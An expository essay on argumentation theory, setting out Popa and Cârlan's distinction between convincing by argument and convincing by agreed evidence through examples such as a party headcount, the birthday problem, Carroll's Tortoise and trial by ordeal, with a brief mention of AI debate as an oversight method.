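# Convincing by Argument and Convincing by Evidence

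## Two ways to end one disagreement

Argumentation theory studies how people use reasons to defend, attack and test claims. Much of it concerns cases in which somebody who doubted a claim comes to accept it after a discussion with somebody who holds it. Most theorists credit the change to the arguments. The argumentation theorists Eugen Octav Popa and Alexandru Cârlan proposed in 2024 that evidence can produce the same change by a separate route, when two people agree on what would show which of them is right and then check. They named the two routes argumentative convincing and evidentiary convincing.

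The standard example is a disagreement about a party, which Mary thinks is a great success and John does not. Mary might point to the music and the location, and John might accept these reasons and give up his claim. *Convincing in Pragma-Dialectics* (Popa, 2024) gives a short dialogue for the case in which her reasons don't convince him. John replies that the music is not really relevant and that what matters is the number of guests, which he puts at only nine. Mary is sure there are more than ten, and John says that with ten he would gladly call the party a success. They now agree that ten or more guests would make the party a great success and that fewer would not. They count the guests and find more than ten, and John changes his mind because of the count, not the music.

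Mary and John begin with a *difference of opinion*, which means that one side holds a claim that the other doubts or denies. Doubt is enough, so they would still have had a difference of opinion if John had only asked Mary why she thought the party was a success. The discussion ends with a change in John's *commitments*, the claims that he accepts and can be held to. A commitment is more public than a belief. John may still privately feel that the evening was dull, but after accepting the rule and seeing the guests, he cannot go on denying in this discussion that the party was a success.

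*Argumentative convincing* is a change of commitment that comes from understanding and accepting someone's argument. It would have happened if John had accepted the point about the music. *Evidentiary convincing* is a change of commitment that comes from examining evidence under an agreed procedure, and it happened when John saw the tenth guest. John and Mary argued before the count, talked to arrange it, and may well have called to each other from room to room during it. Popa's point concerns only the last step, in which a critic may still suspect an unspoken argument. John could have spotted the tenth guest several minutes before Mary did, and given the rule he had accepted, he would have changed his mind then, before she said anything about it.

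The guests are the *agreed evidence*, meaning the objects or events that the parties accept as deciding their dispute, whether or not they are good evidence by an outside standard. A headcount is a crude measure of a party, since a party with ten bored guests would pass, but the guests are still agreed evidence because both parties accept them as such. Popa remarks that the food or the music would have served equally well, provided that two ordinary people could test it by observing together. Evidentiary convincing leaves both parties with the same commitment, but it doesn't guarantee that the commitment is true, and the commitment will be foolish if the rule they agreed on is foolish.

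That rule is the *decision criterion*, which states which finding would make which side right. It has to settle the question whatever the result. If the two had agreed only that ten guests make the party a success, a count of eight would not have ended the dispute, since the party might have succeeded in some other way. Because they also agreed that fewer than ten means no success, either result ends the dispute, and either side could turn out to be wrong.

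The decision criterion is part of a larger set of rules, the *evidentiary procedure*, which covers how the parties will collect and examine the evidence. These rules might settle whether to count now or wait until everyone has arrived, and whether family members count as guests. John may think of such questions only after the count has gone against him, and then the two have to reach a new agreement and count again. Popa distinguishes the procedure from the *evidentiary process*, which is the actual walk through the house. The distinction matters because two people can agree on good rules and still apply them badly, for example by overlooking a door.

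The idea slightly predates the party example. In *Revisiting the Relationship between Arguing and Convincing*, Popa (2022) describes a squabble about a door. One person tells another to close it because it is the other's turn, which the other doubts. Whose turn it is depends on whether today is Wednesday, so they check the calendar, and the doubter goes to close the door. Popa treats their agreement to check as a joint commitment, Margaret Gilbert's term for a shared answerability that neither person can create or cancel alone. Likewise, John cannot drop the ten-guest rule on his own once the tenth guest arrives at the party. Popa also accepts other sources in place of the calendar, such as a rabbi, a dictionary, a mathematics textbook or a university professor.

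The joint paper of 2024 introduced the vocabulary of evidentiary convincing, and Popa's solo paper of the same year added the term "decision criterion" and the distinction between procedure and process. The joint paper treats both argument and evidence as ways of convincing, but in the other two papers Popa holds that arguments by themselves never convince anybody. The distinction between convincing by argument and convincing by evidence does not need this much stronger claim.

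### Why theorists kept the word for arguments

In everyday English, we can say that a glance at the calendar convinced someone it was Wednesday. Argumentation theorists have mostly avoided using "convince" this way, partly on principle and partly, it seems, out of habit.

Not every change of mind counts as convincing. A speaker may sway a listener with a baritone voice or charming body language (Popa's 2022 examples), and seduction, revelation and violence change commitments too. Theorists wanted a word for the respectable case, so they said that a speaker convinces a listener when the listener's commitment changes because of what the speaker offers as a reason, regardless of how the speaker offers it. This definition excludes charm, but it also excludes evidence such as a calendar, which nobody had objected to.

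The tie is especially close in pragma-dialectics, the theory that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed at the University of Amsterdam from the 1970s onwards. They borrowed the idea of a speech act from the philosophy of language. A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as promising or warning, and they distinguished it from its effect on the hearer. Arguing is the act and convincing is its associated effect, much as alarm is the effect associated with warning. They define arguing as trying to convince a rational judge of a standpoint, and convincing as changing a listener in a way that depends on the listener understanding such an act. Under these definitions, a headcount cannot convince anyone because it is not an act of arguing.

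The theory centres on an ideal model called the critical discussion, a perfectly reasonable exchange whose only aim is to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. In *Argumentation Theory and Argumentative Practices*, van Eemeren (2017) describes the model as a benchmark, not an account of how people talk. When he and Grootendorst, the theory's founders, presented it to lawyers, policy-makers and academics in the late 1970s, their listeners asked what they could learn from it about arguing in their own fields. Van Eemeren admits that the two had no adequate answer at the time.

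The model has a protagonist, who defends a claim, an antagonist, who doubts it, and four stages:

1. In the confrontation stage the difference of opinion comes into the open.
2. In the opening stage the parties agree on their roles, their rules and the starting points they share.
3. In the argumentation stage the protagonist gives reasons and the antagonist responds with criticism.
4. In the concluding stage they establish the outcome.

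In *On How To Get Beyond The Opening Stage* (2014), Krabbe writes that the name "opening stage" sometimes confuses even experts, because the stage comes second. He pictures the four stages as rooms in a house. Guests enter through a gym suitable for boxing and hope to reach a room by the garden where there are drinks, but they must first pass through two rooms upstairs.

The parties have much to settle in the opening stage. They must agree whether to discuss the matter at all, rather than draw lots or fight, and whether they want rational conviction or merely a compromise. They also need rules, roles, a logic, a list of admissible kinds of argument, a set of propositions that both accept, and ways to test doubtful cases. Krabbe illustrates this with Polonius and Ophelia, who disagree about whether dolphins are astoundingly intelligent. Before her father may give any reasons, Ophelia has him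 agree to classical logic and truth tables. She in turn accepts scientific journals as authorities and grants that any species that uses proper names must be astoundingly intelligent.

Like Mary and John's ten-guest rule, this last concession reduces a vague dispute to an answerable question, whether dolphins use proper names. But it settles the dispute only if they do. If they don't, Polonius has lost one argument and may look for another. The larger difference is that Polonius then cites a journal, which is a move in the argumentation stage, while Mary and John stop arguing and go to count.

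The rules of pragma-dialectics allow parties who disagree about a premise to consult an encyclopaedia or to carry out an observation or experiment together. Popa objects that this checking is not a speech act, and that a theory made of speech acts therefore depends on something else at the decisive moment.

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst also separate resolving a difference of opinion from settling a dispute. People settle a dispute when they agree to end it by some means, such as a vote or an arbitrator. They resolve a difference of opinion only when they reach a joint conclusion through a regulated exchange of arguments and criticism. This distinction makes sense because the losers of a vote usually still think they were right. John, however, has given up his claim, even though by the letter of the definition he and Mary have only settled their dispute.

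Argumentation theorists are trained to analyze discourse, and out of habit they study what they have the tools for. In a 2022 paper, Popa imagines two people who disagree about how many chairs there are in the next room. Hardly any theorist will take an interest if they walk over and count, but the field will study their disagreement if they stay where they are and argue about it.

### Two older distinctions

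In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle divided the means of persuasion into artistic and non-artistic. The speaker creates the artistic means but only has to find and use the non-artistic ones, which already exist. Aristotle was thinking of the law courts, and under non-artistic means he lists laws, witnesses, contracts, oaths and the evidence of slaves under torture. Argument may seem to belong with the artistic means and evidence with the non-artistic.

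Aristotle's distinction does not always match Popa and Cârlan's. Aristotle asked where the means of persuasion came from, while Popa and Cârlan ask whether the person accepted somebody's reason or examined something under an agreed rule. Suppose that John says he can do fifty push-ups, Mary doubts it, and they agree that he will try. The push-ups do not exist until John does them to persuade Mary, so by Aristotle's test they are artistic means. Yet Mary changes her mind by watching, just as John changed his by counting guests who were already in the house.

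The same object can therefore be used in an argument or as evidence. Popa gives the example of a book that both parties regard as authoritative. If Mary says that a claim is true because it is in the book, she is arguing. If both parties agree that a certain paragraph will decide the matter and open the book together, the paragraph is agreed evidence. Evidence can thus consist of words, so "words against things" summarizes the distinction poorly.

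The distinction between convincing by argument and convincing by evidence is separate from the one between rational and emotional persuasion. Both kinds of convincing are meant to be rational. If John gives in because Mary is charming, neither has taken place. If he is delighted to see a tenth guest come through the door, he is still convinced by evidence, because he changes his commitment in response to the guest. Readers who associate argument with rhetoric and evidence with science might think convincing by evidence is always the more rational of the two, but a headcount made in the dark is a worse reason to change one's mind than a decent argument.

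The underlying idea is ancient, as Popa acknowledges. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates observes that people quickly settle disagreements about number by counting, about size by measuring, and about weight by using a scale. They become enemies when they disagree about what is just, beautiful or good and cannot reach a satisfactory decision.

Socrates leaves out the case in which a test exists but the person who must decide can't carry it out. The judge in AI debate is often in this position. AI debate is a method for overseeing AI systems in which two of them argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI model picks the winner. The judge is like someone on the street who has to say how many guests are in a house while two people at the window call down different numbers. How far to trust the verdict depends on whether the judge can check anything or has only the arguments to go on.

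## How an argument can change a mind

A judge who has only arguments to go on needs them to be able to change a mind, and Popa denies that they can. He rejects the seemingly obvious view that a listener who accepts some premises and sees that they support a conclusion therefore comes to accept the conclusion.

### The conditions for arguing and convincing

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst turned this picture into a list of conditions, much as philosophers of language had done for promising. A speaker who argues for an opinion must believe that:

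- the listener does not already fully accept the opinion;
- the listener will accept the premises;
- the listener will accept the premises as a justification of the opinion.

The speaker must also be sincere, which means finding the opinion and the premises acceptable and thinking that the premises justify the opinion. *Sincere and Insincere Arguing* (Dalla Rosa and Mancini, 2024) describes arguing as superfluous when the listener seems to agree already, pointless when the listener seems sure to reject the premises, and manipulative when the speaker is insincere. The paper adds that insincere arguing is still arguing, just as a promise that the speaker doesn't intend to keep is still a promise.

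To be convinced by an argument, a listener must accept the speaker's opinion, accept the premises offered for it, and accept that those premises justify it. A speaker can therefore argue properly without convincing anyone.

Popa finds fault with both sets of conditions. Those for arguing depend only on what the speaker believes, and speakers can be wrong. In his example, a speaker argues for higher taxes while thinking that the listener already wants them. The argument should be a waste of time, but it might still succeed if the listener wants lower taxes. The conditions for convincing have a more serious gap, because they don't require the argument to cause the listener's change of mind. A listener could hear the argument, change their mind for an unrelated reason, and still meet all the conditions. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst say elsewhere that the change must depend on the listener's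 rational considerations, but Popa objects that they never explain what these are or how they connect the argument to the change.

He also notices that "accept" is used in three senses. Someone can *hold* a claim they are already committed to, *add* a claim because another person has just proposed it, or *recognise* an utterance as a justification rather than an illustration or an explanation. A speaker who argues must believe that the listener doesn't hold the opinion, will add the premises, and will recognise them as a justification. Once the argument has worked, the listener is supposed to hold all of these claims. Holding and adding are independent, since people often add claims they had never considered, for example because they trust the speaker. Popa's whole case depends on when the listener accepts the premises, which is hard to see when the same word is used for all three senses.

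### Prover and Skeptic

In *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction* (2015), the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes explains how a listener gets from premises to conclusion by describing a deductive proof as a specialised conversation between two imaginary people. Prover wants to establish a conclusion, and Skeptic wants to stop her, within limits. Prover first asks Skeptic to grant some premises, then puts forward statements that she says must follow. She may ask for more premises along the way.

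Skeptic has three moves. He can grant a premise, offer a counterexample, or ask Prover to explain a step she has taken too quickly. A counterexample is a situation where everything he has granted is true and Prover's next statement is false. He needs to be able to ask for explanations because a step can have no counterexamples and still persuade nobody. Prover might get Skeptic to grant the basic axioms of arithmetic and then announce Fermat's Last Theorem (no two positive cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for all higher powers). Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, so Skeptic will never find a counterexample, but Prover has not helped him see why it is true.

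Most proofs are written by one person for readers who can't interrupt. Dutilh Novaes argues that the method has nonetheless absorbed Skeptic's role, because a mathematician writing a proof must leave no room for counterexamples and must make the steps small enough for the intended readers to follow.

*Revisiting the Relationship between Arguing and Convincing* mainly criticizes an account in her later book on deduction. In that account, Skeptic becomes convinced if he accepts the premises, has no counterexample, and finds each step clear and convincing. Popa asks what was left to disagree about if Skeptic accepts the premises.

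### Too much agreement or too little

In the squabble about the door, Prover might ask Skeptic whether he agrees that it is his turn and that people should close the door when it is their turn. If he agrees with both, he already held everything that leads to her conclusion, and the natural reply is that he had forgotten. If he denies that it is his turn, the two now disagree about the turn as well as the door. Popa's argument generalises from this:

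1. Before hearing an argument, a listener either holds all of its premises or does not. The premises include any rule that leads from the others to the conclusion.
2. A listener who holds them all is already committed to the conclusion. The disagreement was only apparent, and the argument served as a reminder.
3. A listener who does not hold them all now has a second disagreement with the speaker and no reason to give way on the first.
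4. Either way, the argument has not convinced the listener.

Popa credits the idea to Krabbe, who came to it by considering how much work the opening stage requires. In *On How To Get Beyond The Opening Stage*, Krabbe observes that people can't know in advance which premises and rules they will need, so they can't tell when they have agreed on enough. A quarrel over one premise might require a new discussion with its own opening stage, and so on without end. But if they did agree on everything, they would have little left to argue about, because their agreements would already determine whether a successful argument exists. Krabbe calls these the completion problem and the fixity problem.

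His remedy is to spread the work over several stages. Before a discussion starts, people would decide whether to have it and under which general rules. In the opening stage they would choose their roles, a logic and the permitted kinds of argument, using simple offers that each side accepts or rejects. They would settle the details of testing only when somebody disputes something, in a *metadialogue*, a conversation about the conversation. The doubter could also concede further premises during the argument. Krabbe thinks this mostly relieves the completion problem and removes the fixity problem.

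Popa disagrees because, for each premise introduced late, he can ask whether the doubter already held it. He makes a similar complaint about pragma-dialectics. In that theory, when someone disputes a premise, the parties first check whether it is on their list of agreed premises, and if it isn't, they may test it. Popa objects that ideal discussants shouldn't need to look up what they agreed, and that the list is pointless if they can use premises that aren't on it. Using an unlisted premise as if it were agreed also comes close to begging the question, which van Eemeren and Grootendorst define in almost those words.

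Popa names the two halves of the dilemma after philosophers who complained about them. The Kuhn problem is having too much common ground. At a colloquium in London in 1965, Thomas Kuhn asked how he could persuade Karl Popper to see a rabbit where Popper saw a duck, when Popper already knew everything Kuhn knew about scientific development. The Kekes problem, having too little common ground, is named after John Kekes, who asked what a marine could say to persuade a transcendental meditator, or a philosophy professor to persuade a junkie, when their moral outlooks are so far apart that neither can explain a position to the other.

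Kuhn's complaint is an awkward example for Popa. Kuhn was frustrated because he and Popper shared so much knowledge and still disagreed. If shared premises made a disagreement merely apparent, reminding Popper of them should have been enough to convince him. Popa could reply that the two must have differed over some rule for interpreting the facts, but then they would have had too little common ground, and the example would fit Kekes's account instead.

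### Where an argument can lead

In his 2024 paper, Popa sorts what can happen after someone gives an argument into four routes:

| Did the parties discuss the premises beforehand? | The listener's response | Popa's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Already holds them | The difference of opinion was only apparent, and the speaker has reminded the listener |
| Yes | Does not accept them | The difference is real, and using these premises was a mistake |
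| No | Rejects them on hearing them | The difference is real, and nobody has changed their mind |
| No | Adds them on the spot | The difference was only a gap in information, and the speaker has taught the listener something |

Popa doesn't count any of these results as convincing. But when the listener rejects a premise, the two can agree to test it. If they find conclusive evidence, one of them changes a commitment, and Popa calls this convincing. If they find none, both should suspend judgment, because they had agreed to settle the question by evidence. He concludes that people argue to find out whether they really disagree and use evidence to find out whether their claims are acceptable.

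Popa (2022), in *On the rational resolution of (deep) disagreements*, applies the same idea to what philosophers call deep disagreements, which supposedly resist reasoned resolution because the parties differ over fundamental principles. He argues that all actual disagreements are deep and that the ones that seem shallow are misunderstandings. In his view, the parties can resolve an actual disagreement by experiencing facts together, and arguments help only by restating the question in a form that facts can settle.

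For this to work, Prover and Skeptic need a kind of agreement that leaves their disagreement in place. Agreeing on one more premise would only show that they had agreed all along, so Popa turned in 2022 to joint commitment. When Prover and Skeptic undertake to look at the calendar, they commit themselves to looking and to abiding by the result. They can agree completely about the test while one expects Wednesday and the other Thursday. Popa also applies joint commitment to reminders. If the two have an old agreement about whose turn it is, Prover can use an argument to remind Skeptic of it, and Skeptic can't simply drop the agreement.

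Joint commitment explains well why Skeptic has to accept a result he dislikes. But the test also relies on the rule that it is Skeptic's turn on Wednesdays, which he must either have held already or have accepted when Prover proposed it. Popa allows either, because Skeptic still doesn't know what the rule will require of him today. He can accept the rule and sincerely deny that he has to close the door. The same kind of ignorance seems to leave room for an argument to convince him.

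### Twenty-three birthdays

The main objection to Popa is that people do not accept everything that follows from what they accept. Suppose Prover says that in a random group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. Skeptic thinks this is absurd and puts the chance at about 6%. Ignoring leap years, he grants that a year has 365 days, that all birthdays are equally likely, and that one person's birthday doesn't affect another's. He also grants the ordinary rules for combining probabilities.

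Prover starts with the chance that nobody shares a birthday and imagines the people entering a room one at a time. The second person avoids the first person's birthday with probability 364/365. If those two differ, the third has 363 free days out of 365. By the time the 23rd person comes in, 22 days are taken and 343 are free. She multiplies these probabilities:

P(no shared birthday) = 364/365 × 363/365 × … × 343/365 ≈ 0.493

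P(at least one shared birthday) ≈ 1 − 0.493 = 0.507

With 22 people the answer would be about 0.476, so 23 is the smallest group in which a match is more likely than not.

Prover can also explain Skeptic's mistake. Skeptic had imagined himself in the room and asked whether any of the other 22 people would share his birthday. The chance of that is 1 − (364/365)²², or about 0.059. But 23 people form 253 pairs, and only 22 of those pairs include him. Skeptic sees that he answered the wrong question and changes his mind.

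Skeptic held all the premises beforehand, so Popa should say that the disagreement was only apparent and that Prover reminded him. But a minute earlier, Skeptic and Prover would have bet against each other at very different odds. And Skeptic hadn't forgotten the answer, because he never knew it.

Popa partly concedes this in his 2022 paper on arguing and convincing. He imagines Prover arguing that a President Jones won't run again because there have been so many shootings. Skeptic sees no connection until she explains that the president is a conservative, that conservatives support gun rights, how those rights affect shootings, and how voters are likely to react. Popa admits that "reminding" is an implausible name for this. He points out that in the *Meno*, Plato could say that Socrates reminded a slave how to double the area of a square only because Plato believed in an immortal soul that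 had acquired its knowledge before birth. He still maintains that Skeptic in some sense already agreed, because he accepted each of Prover's statements without further argument.

Whether that is true depends on how we count commitments. If people are committed to everything that follows from what they accept, Skeptic was committed to 0.507 from the start. But he was also committed to his stated denial of it, which he withdrew because of Prover's argument. If people are committed only to what they have accepted, 0.507 is a new commitment. Either way, something changed because he understood an argument, which is what argumentative convincing means. Skeptic could also have kept his denial and withdrawn a premise, perhaps by objecting that real birthdays are not spread evenly over the year. So the argument did more than remind him of something he already accepted. He learned from it that he could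 not keep all his claims, and he had to decide which to give up.

Psychologists have good evidence that people often miss what follows from what they accept. Dutilh Novaes, in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, reports that participants in experiments since the 1960s have done poorly on deductive tasks. They tend to judge an argument valid if they find its conclusion believable, even when told to consider only whether the conclusion follows. She also explains that each step in a proof may be simple and add little, but a long enough chain of them can lead to a conclusion the reader would never have guessed.

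People can also hold premises for years without seeing where they lead. In *Can arguments change minds?* (2023), Dutilh Novaes gives the example of Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a Kansas congregation known for picketing funerals with homophobic signs. In 2009 she joined Twitter to spread the church's teachings and began long debates with critics, including David Abitbol, a web designer in Jerusalem. Some of them knew the Bible well. She already accepted its authority, and arguing about it led her to see inconsistencies in the church's doctrine. She left in November 2012 and lost nearly all contact with her family. Dutilh Novaes cautions that this is Phelps-Roper's own account, that she already had some doubts, and that she had come to care about the people arguing with her. But if the arguments had even part of the effect she describes, they did more than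 remind her of what she already believed.

### Checking real groups instead

Prover and Skeptic could have tested the birthday claim on real groups of 23 people, such as the 22 players and the referee at a football match. In 20 matches, they should find a shared birthday at about one if Skeptic's 6% is right, and at about ten if Prover is right. Twenty matches would therefore be enough to shake Skeptic's confidence, but not to show that the chance is above one half. The true figure exceeds one half by only 0.007, and they would need nearly 19,000 groups before this margin was twice the typical sampling error.

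The calculation gives a precise answer in a minute, but it assumes that birthdays are independent and evenly spread. Checking football matches would test the claim without that assumption. (Uneven birthdays would make a shared birthday slightly more likely.) But Skeptic could check matches for years without learning *why* the chance is so high. Prover's remark about the 253 pairs explains why, and Dutilh Novaes thinks proofs exist largely to supply such explanations.

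Popa might answer that a calculation is a kind of examination. Just as John could have spotted the tenth guest before Mary did, Skeptic could have multiplied the fractions before Prover spoke. The two could even agree that the product will decide the matter and work it out on a calculator, and the number on the display would then be agreed evidence. This is a fair description of the arithmetic, but Skeptic must first see that Prover's product answers the question and that his own does not. He learns this from her point about the pairs, not from the display. He might have thought of it without her, but he didn't, and her explanation changed his mind.

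### What the Tortoise would not grant

Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) illustrates another weakness in Popa's second step, from holding the premises to being committed to the conclusion. Achilles shows the Tortoise two premises from Euclid: things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The Tortoise accepts both but doesn't yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this as a third premise, then asks why he should accept the conclusion now. Achilles needs a fourth premise, which says that if the first three are true, the conclusion must be true. Each new premise requires another in the same way, so the list never ends.

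The usual moral of Carroll's example is that adding a rule of inference as another premise isn't enough, because the listener still has to draw the conclusion. Popa counts the rules among the premises so that a listener who accepts them all has nothing left to do. But the Tortoise accepts them all and still hasn't accepted the conclusion. For most people, the step from premises to conclusion in this example is tiny, and they take it without noticing. Skeptic faced a much larger step, and Prover helped him by dividing it into smaller ones that he could take.

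Carroll's story also shows a limit to what an arguer can do. Prover can make her steps smaller, but she cannot take them for Skeptic. Dutilh Novaes accepts this, and notes that even a correct mathematical proof may fail to persuade. Evidence has the same limit. If the Tortoise had agreed that it was his turn on Wednesdays, and then saw that it was Wednesday, he could still ask why he should conclude that it was his turn.

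### Premises accepted on the spot

So far Skeptic has already believed all the premises. Often, though, the listener has never heard one of them before and accepts it when the speaker states it. Popa describes this as teaching. The listener treats the speaker as better informed, and it turns out that they disagreed because the listener lacked information.

This is sometimes right. A man who thinks a shop is open until his neighbour mentions the public holiday was hardly in a dispute with anybody. But ignorance often lies behind real disagreements too. At the party, John denied that there were ten guests because he didn't know about the tenth. When he learns of this guest by counting, Popa says his disagreement with Mary was real and the evidence convinced him. If he had taken Mary's word for it instead, Popa would say the disagreement was only apparent. Yet John's opinion before he learned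 of the guest was the same in both cases, so how he learned of the guest can't determine whether he and Mary really disagreed.

Another case from Dutilh Novaes makes it harder to deny that an argument can change a mind. Derek Black's father founded the white supremacist website Stormfront, and the movement expected Black to become one of its leaders. At 21, Black enrolled at New College of Florida, where other students shunned Black when they found out. A few Jewish students began inviting Black to their Shabbat dinners, and some of the guests challenged Black's views. Black would cite 12 studies on race and IQ, and they would reply with 150 newer and better ones and explain how the statistics worked. Black gave up one claim after another over a year or two and publicly renounced white supremacy in 2013.

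Black learned things from the other students, so some of this can reasonably be called "teaching". But Black had helped to produce a radio show promoting white supremacy, so Black and the other guests really did disagree. The case also mixes evidence and argument, since reading the studies may have been closer to examining evidence, while following an explanation of statistics means understanding reasons. Friendship mattered too. Dutilh Novaes thinks that people seriously consider an argument only after it has reached them and they have decided that its source deserves a hearing, and Black had come to respect the people at those dinners. She also warns that people rationalise, so even Black may not know how much the arguments contributed to the change.

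It therefore seems better to count teaching as argumentative convincing whenever the listener at first doubted or denied the claim and came to accept it because of the reasons offered. Popa is right that accepting a premise on the spot involves trust, and this trust is a weakness. If John takes Mary's word that there are ten guests and concludes that the party is a success, he reasons correctly from a premise he hasn't checked. If she has miscounted, he will be wrong too, and he can't discover the mistake by going over the argument again.

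## How examined evidence can change a mind

John would not have to rely on Mary's word if he counted the guests himself. He might find the tenth guest before she did and change his mind before she said anything. Popa concludes from this that evidence can convince without a speech act.

### Natural and non-natural meaning

Popa ties the difference between evidence and argument to a distinction that the philosopher Paul Grice drew in *Meaning* (1957). Grice noticed that people use the verb "mean" in two ways. They say that a child's spots mean measles, and that three rings on a bus's bell mean the bus is full. If the spots mean measles, the child must have measles, but three rings can mean the bus is full even when the conductor rang by mistake and there are plenty of seats. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural.

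Non-natural meaning depends on what somebody intends. On Grice's account, the conductor means that the bus is full if he intends his ringing to make people believe it, and intends them to believe it partly because they recognise what he is trying to do.

Grice illustrated this with a jealous husband, Mr X. In one version, somebody shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. In the other, somebody draws the same scene and shows him the drawing. Mr X would have learned just as much from the photograph if he had found it by accident. He learns something from the drawing only if he thinks the artist wants to inform him and isn't merely doodling. For Popa, the tenth guest is like the photograph, because John learns the same thing whether Mary points the guest out or he notices the guest himself.

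But people can also find arguments by accident. If Skeptic had picked up Prover's birthday calculation from the pavement, it could have changed his mind just as well. He would have had to understand the sentences, but he would not have cared whether the writer wanted to persuade anyone or was practising for an exam. Grice himself noticed this difficulty in *Utterer's Meaning and Intentions* (1969), where he observed that a speaker who draws a conclusion from premises expects the listener to be convinced by the premises, not by recognizing what she intends.

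Grice's distinction also explains only how John learns the number of guests, not how he learns that he was wrong about the party. Ten people in a house naturally mean that the house holds at least ten people. They don't naturally mean that the party is a success, since many dull parties have fifty guests. John gets from the number to the success through a rule that he and Mary made by talking. Popa's point about timing still holds, because they finished making the rule before the count began, and John needed no further words from Mary to be convinced by the result.

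### Whether the evidence hides an argument

In 1984, van Eemeren and Grootendorst had thought that a similar case did contain an argument. In their view, someone who shows another person a set of fingerprints to justify an accusation is arguing without words. The unspoken argument is that the culprit left these prints, they are X's, and so X is the culprit. They add that showing the prints is not enough, because the other person must connect what he sees with an interpretation of this kind. A critic could likewise find an unspoken argument at the party, namely that the tenth guest is here, ten guests make a success, and so the party is a success.

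Popa agrees that showing the prints is not enough by itself. But the parties can supply what is missing by agreeing on a procedure beforehand, and then neither has to show the other anything. If they have agreed that the thief left the prints on the safe and that a match will identify him, either of them can look at the match on their own and know who did it.

This is a good reply as far as speech acts go. John does infer something when he sees the tenth guest, but he does it in his own head, and van Eemeren and Grootendorst define arguing as something one person does to convince another. Similarly, a doctor who sees a child's spots can infer measles without anyone arguing for that conclusion. The objection is stronger when the parties have not agreed on how to interpret the evidence. A defendant will rarely grant that whoever left the prints committed the crime. He may say that he visited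 the house the day before, and then the prosecutor has to give reasons to think he left the prints during the burglary. A juror who accepts those reasons changes her mind because of an argument *about* the prints. Much courtroom evidence works this way, so fingerprints are a better example for van Eemeren and Grootendorst than a headcount would have been.

A more modest critic could grant that the guests change John's mind about the number but deny that they change it about the party. On this view, the count only establishes the premise that there are at least ten guests, and Mary then changes John's mind about the party by arguing from that premise. Popa replies that Mary would have nothing left to argue about, because she and John have already agreed on what number would make the party a success. Once they both know the number, their disagreement is over. If Mary spelled out the conclusion,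 she would only be reminding John of what they agreed.

Popa is right about the party because the ten-guest rule decides the question either way. Suppose John had conceded only that a good turnout counts in a party's favour. He could then accept that there are eleven guests and still deny that the party is a success, because half of them want to leave. Mary would have to argue that the turnout matters more than the mood, and the count would give her one premise for that argument. Similarly, two doctors might disagree about whether to prescribe a drug and agree to find out whether it lowers blood pressure. If it does, they still have to argue about its side effects and its cost. The critic's description fits these cases well. How far evidence settles a dispute depends on how much of the question the parties have agreed to let it decide.

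The remaining objection comes from the definitions of pragma-dialectics, in which people *resolve* a difference of opinion by exchanging arguments and criticism, and merely *settle* it when they end it in some other way. Popa accepts that by these definitions Mary and John gave up on resolving their difference when they went off to count, but he adds that the theory's own tests of disputed premises would then be settlements too. The definitions also have the odd consequence that Mary and John can resolve their difference if she cites an expert's opinion in an argument and he accepts it, but can only settle it if they ring the expert together and hear the same opinion.

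Still, van Eemeren and Grootendorst had noticed a real difference. Suppose John and Mary toss a coin and agree to call the party a success if it lands heads. It does, and John accepts the result. He can consistently add that he still finds the party dreary and thinks it a failure, because the coin gave him no reason to think otherwise. After the headcount, he can't say this without going back on the rule. The useful distinction is therefore between procedures that the parties accept as showing who is right and procedures that they accept only as a way to stop arguing. A headcount is the first kind, even though nobody argues while it is going on, and coin tosses and most votes are the second.

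### Agreed evidence and good evidence

People have sometimes treated procedures that were no better than a coin toss as evidence. In the medieval ordeal of hot iron, the accused carried a piece of glowing iron for several paces, and a priest inspected the bandaged hand three days later. A clean wound meant innocence, and a festering one meant guilt. People who believed that God would protect the innocent took the state of the hand to show who was right. For them it was agreed evidence, and anyone who changed their mind on seeing the hand was convinced by evidence in Popa's sense.

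The entry "Evidence" in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, by Thomas Kelly, distinguishes several roles that philosophers have given to evidence. It justifies beliefs, and rational people adjust their beliefs to it. It is also a guide to the truth, as a symptom is a guide to a disease. And it gives people who hold rival theories a neutral way to settle their disagreements, so it has to be public, which means both sides can examine it. This requirement is awkward for philosophers who think that a person's evidence consists of private experiences, since nobody else can examine those.

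Evidence that all sides agree to accept is neutral between them almost by definition, but it may not show what is true. In a trial by hot iron, whether the burn festers depends on infection and on how long the iron touched the skin. If the burns of guilty and innocent people fester equally often, a festering burn should not change anyone's estimate of guilt, however sincerely they all agreed to the test.

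Someone can also have good evidence that is not agreed evidence. If Mary stood at the door all evening and greeted twelve people, her memory is excellent evidence for her that there are more than ten guests. But it is not agreed evidence unless John accepts that it settles the matter, and he might reasonably prefer to count.

Defining evidence by agreement lets a historian describe how the ordeal changed people's minds without first working out who was guilty. It also keeps the complaint that someone broke the agreed rules separate from the complaint that the rules were bad. The ordeal's verdict is worthless even if the priest inspects the hand honestly, but he has cheated only if he breaks the rules, for example by swapping the bandages.

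When we say that evidence convinced someone, we usually imply that they had a good reason to change their mind. The definition by agreement leaves open whether they did. Popa knows this and sets aside the question of what makes a procedure rational. That seems acceptable in an account of how people change their minds. But anyone who wants to know whether people *should* have changed their minds has to ask separately whether the agreed test reliably leads to the truth, because the parties' agreement doesn't establish that it does.

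### What John needs in order to see a guest

Anyone who calls evidence a neutral arbiter assumes that people with different theories can observe the same thing. Philosophers of science have long doubted this. Pierre Duhem, an early twentieth-century physicist, imagined a visitor to a laboratory who sees a man watching an iron bar swing. The man says that he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. However long the visitor stares at the bar, he won't see any resistance, because he doesn't know the theory that connects the two. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), N. R. Hanson asked whether the astronomers Tycho Brahe, who thought that the sun moved around the earth, and Johannes Kepler, who thought that the earth turned, would see the same thing at dawn. He answered that in an important sense they would not.

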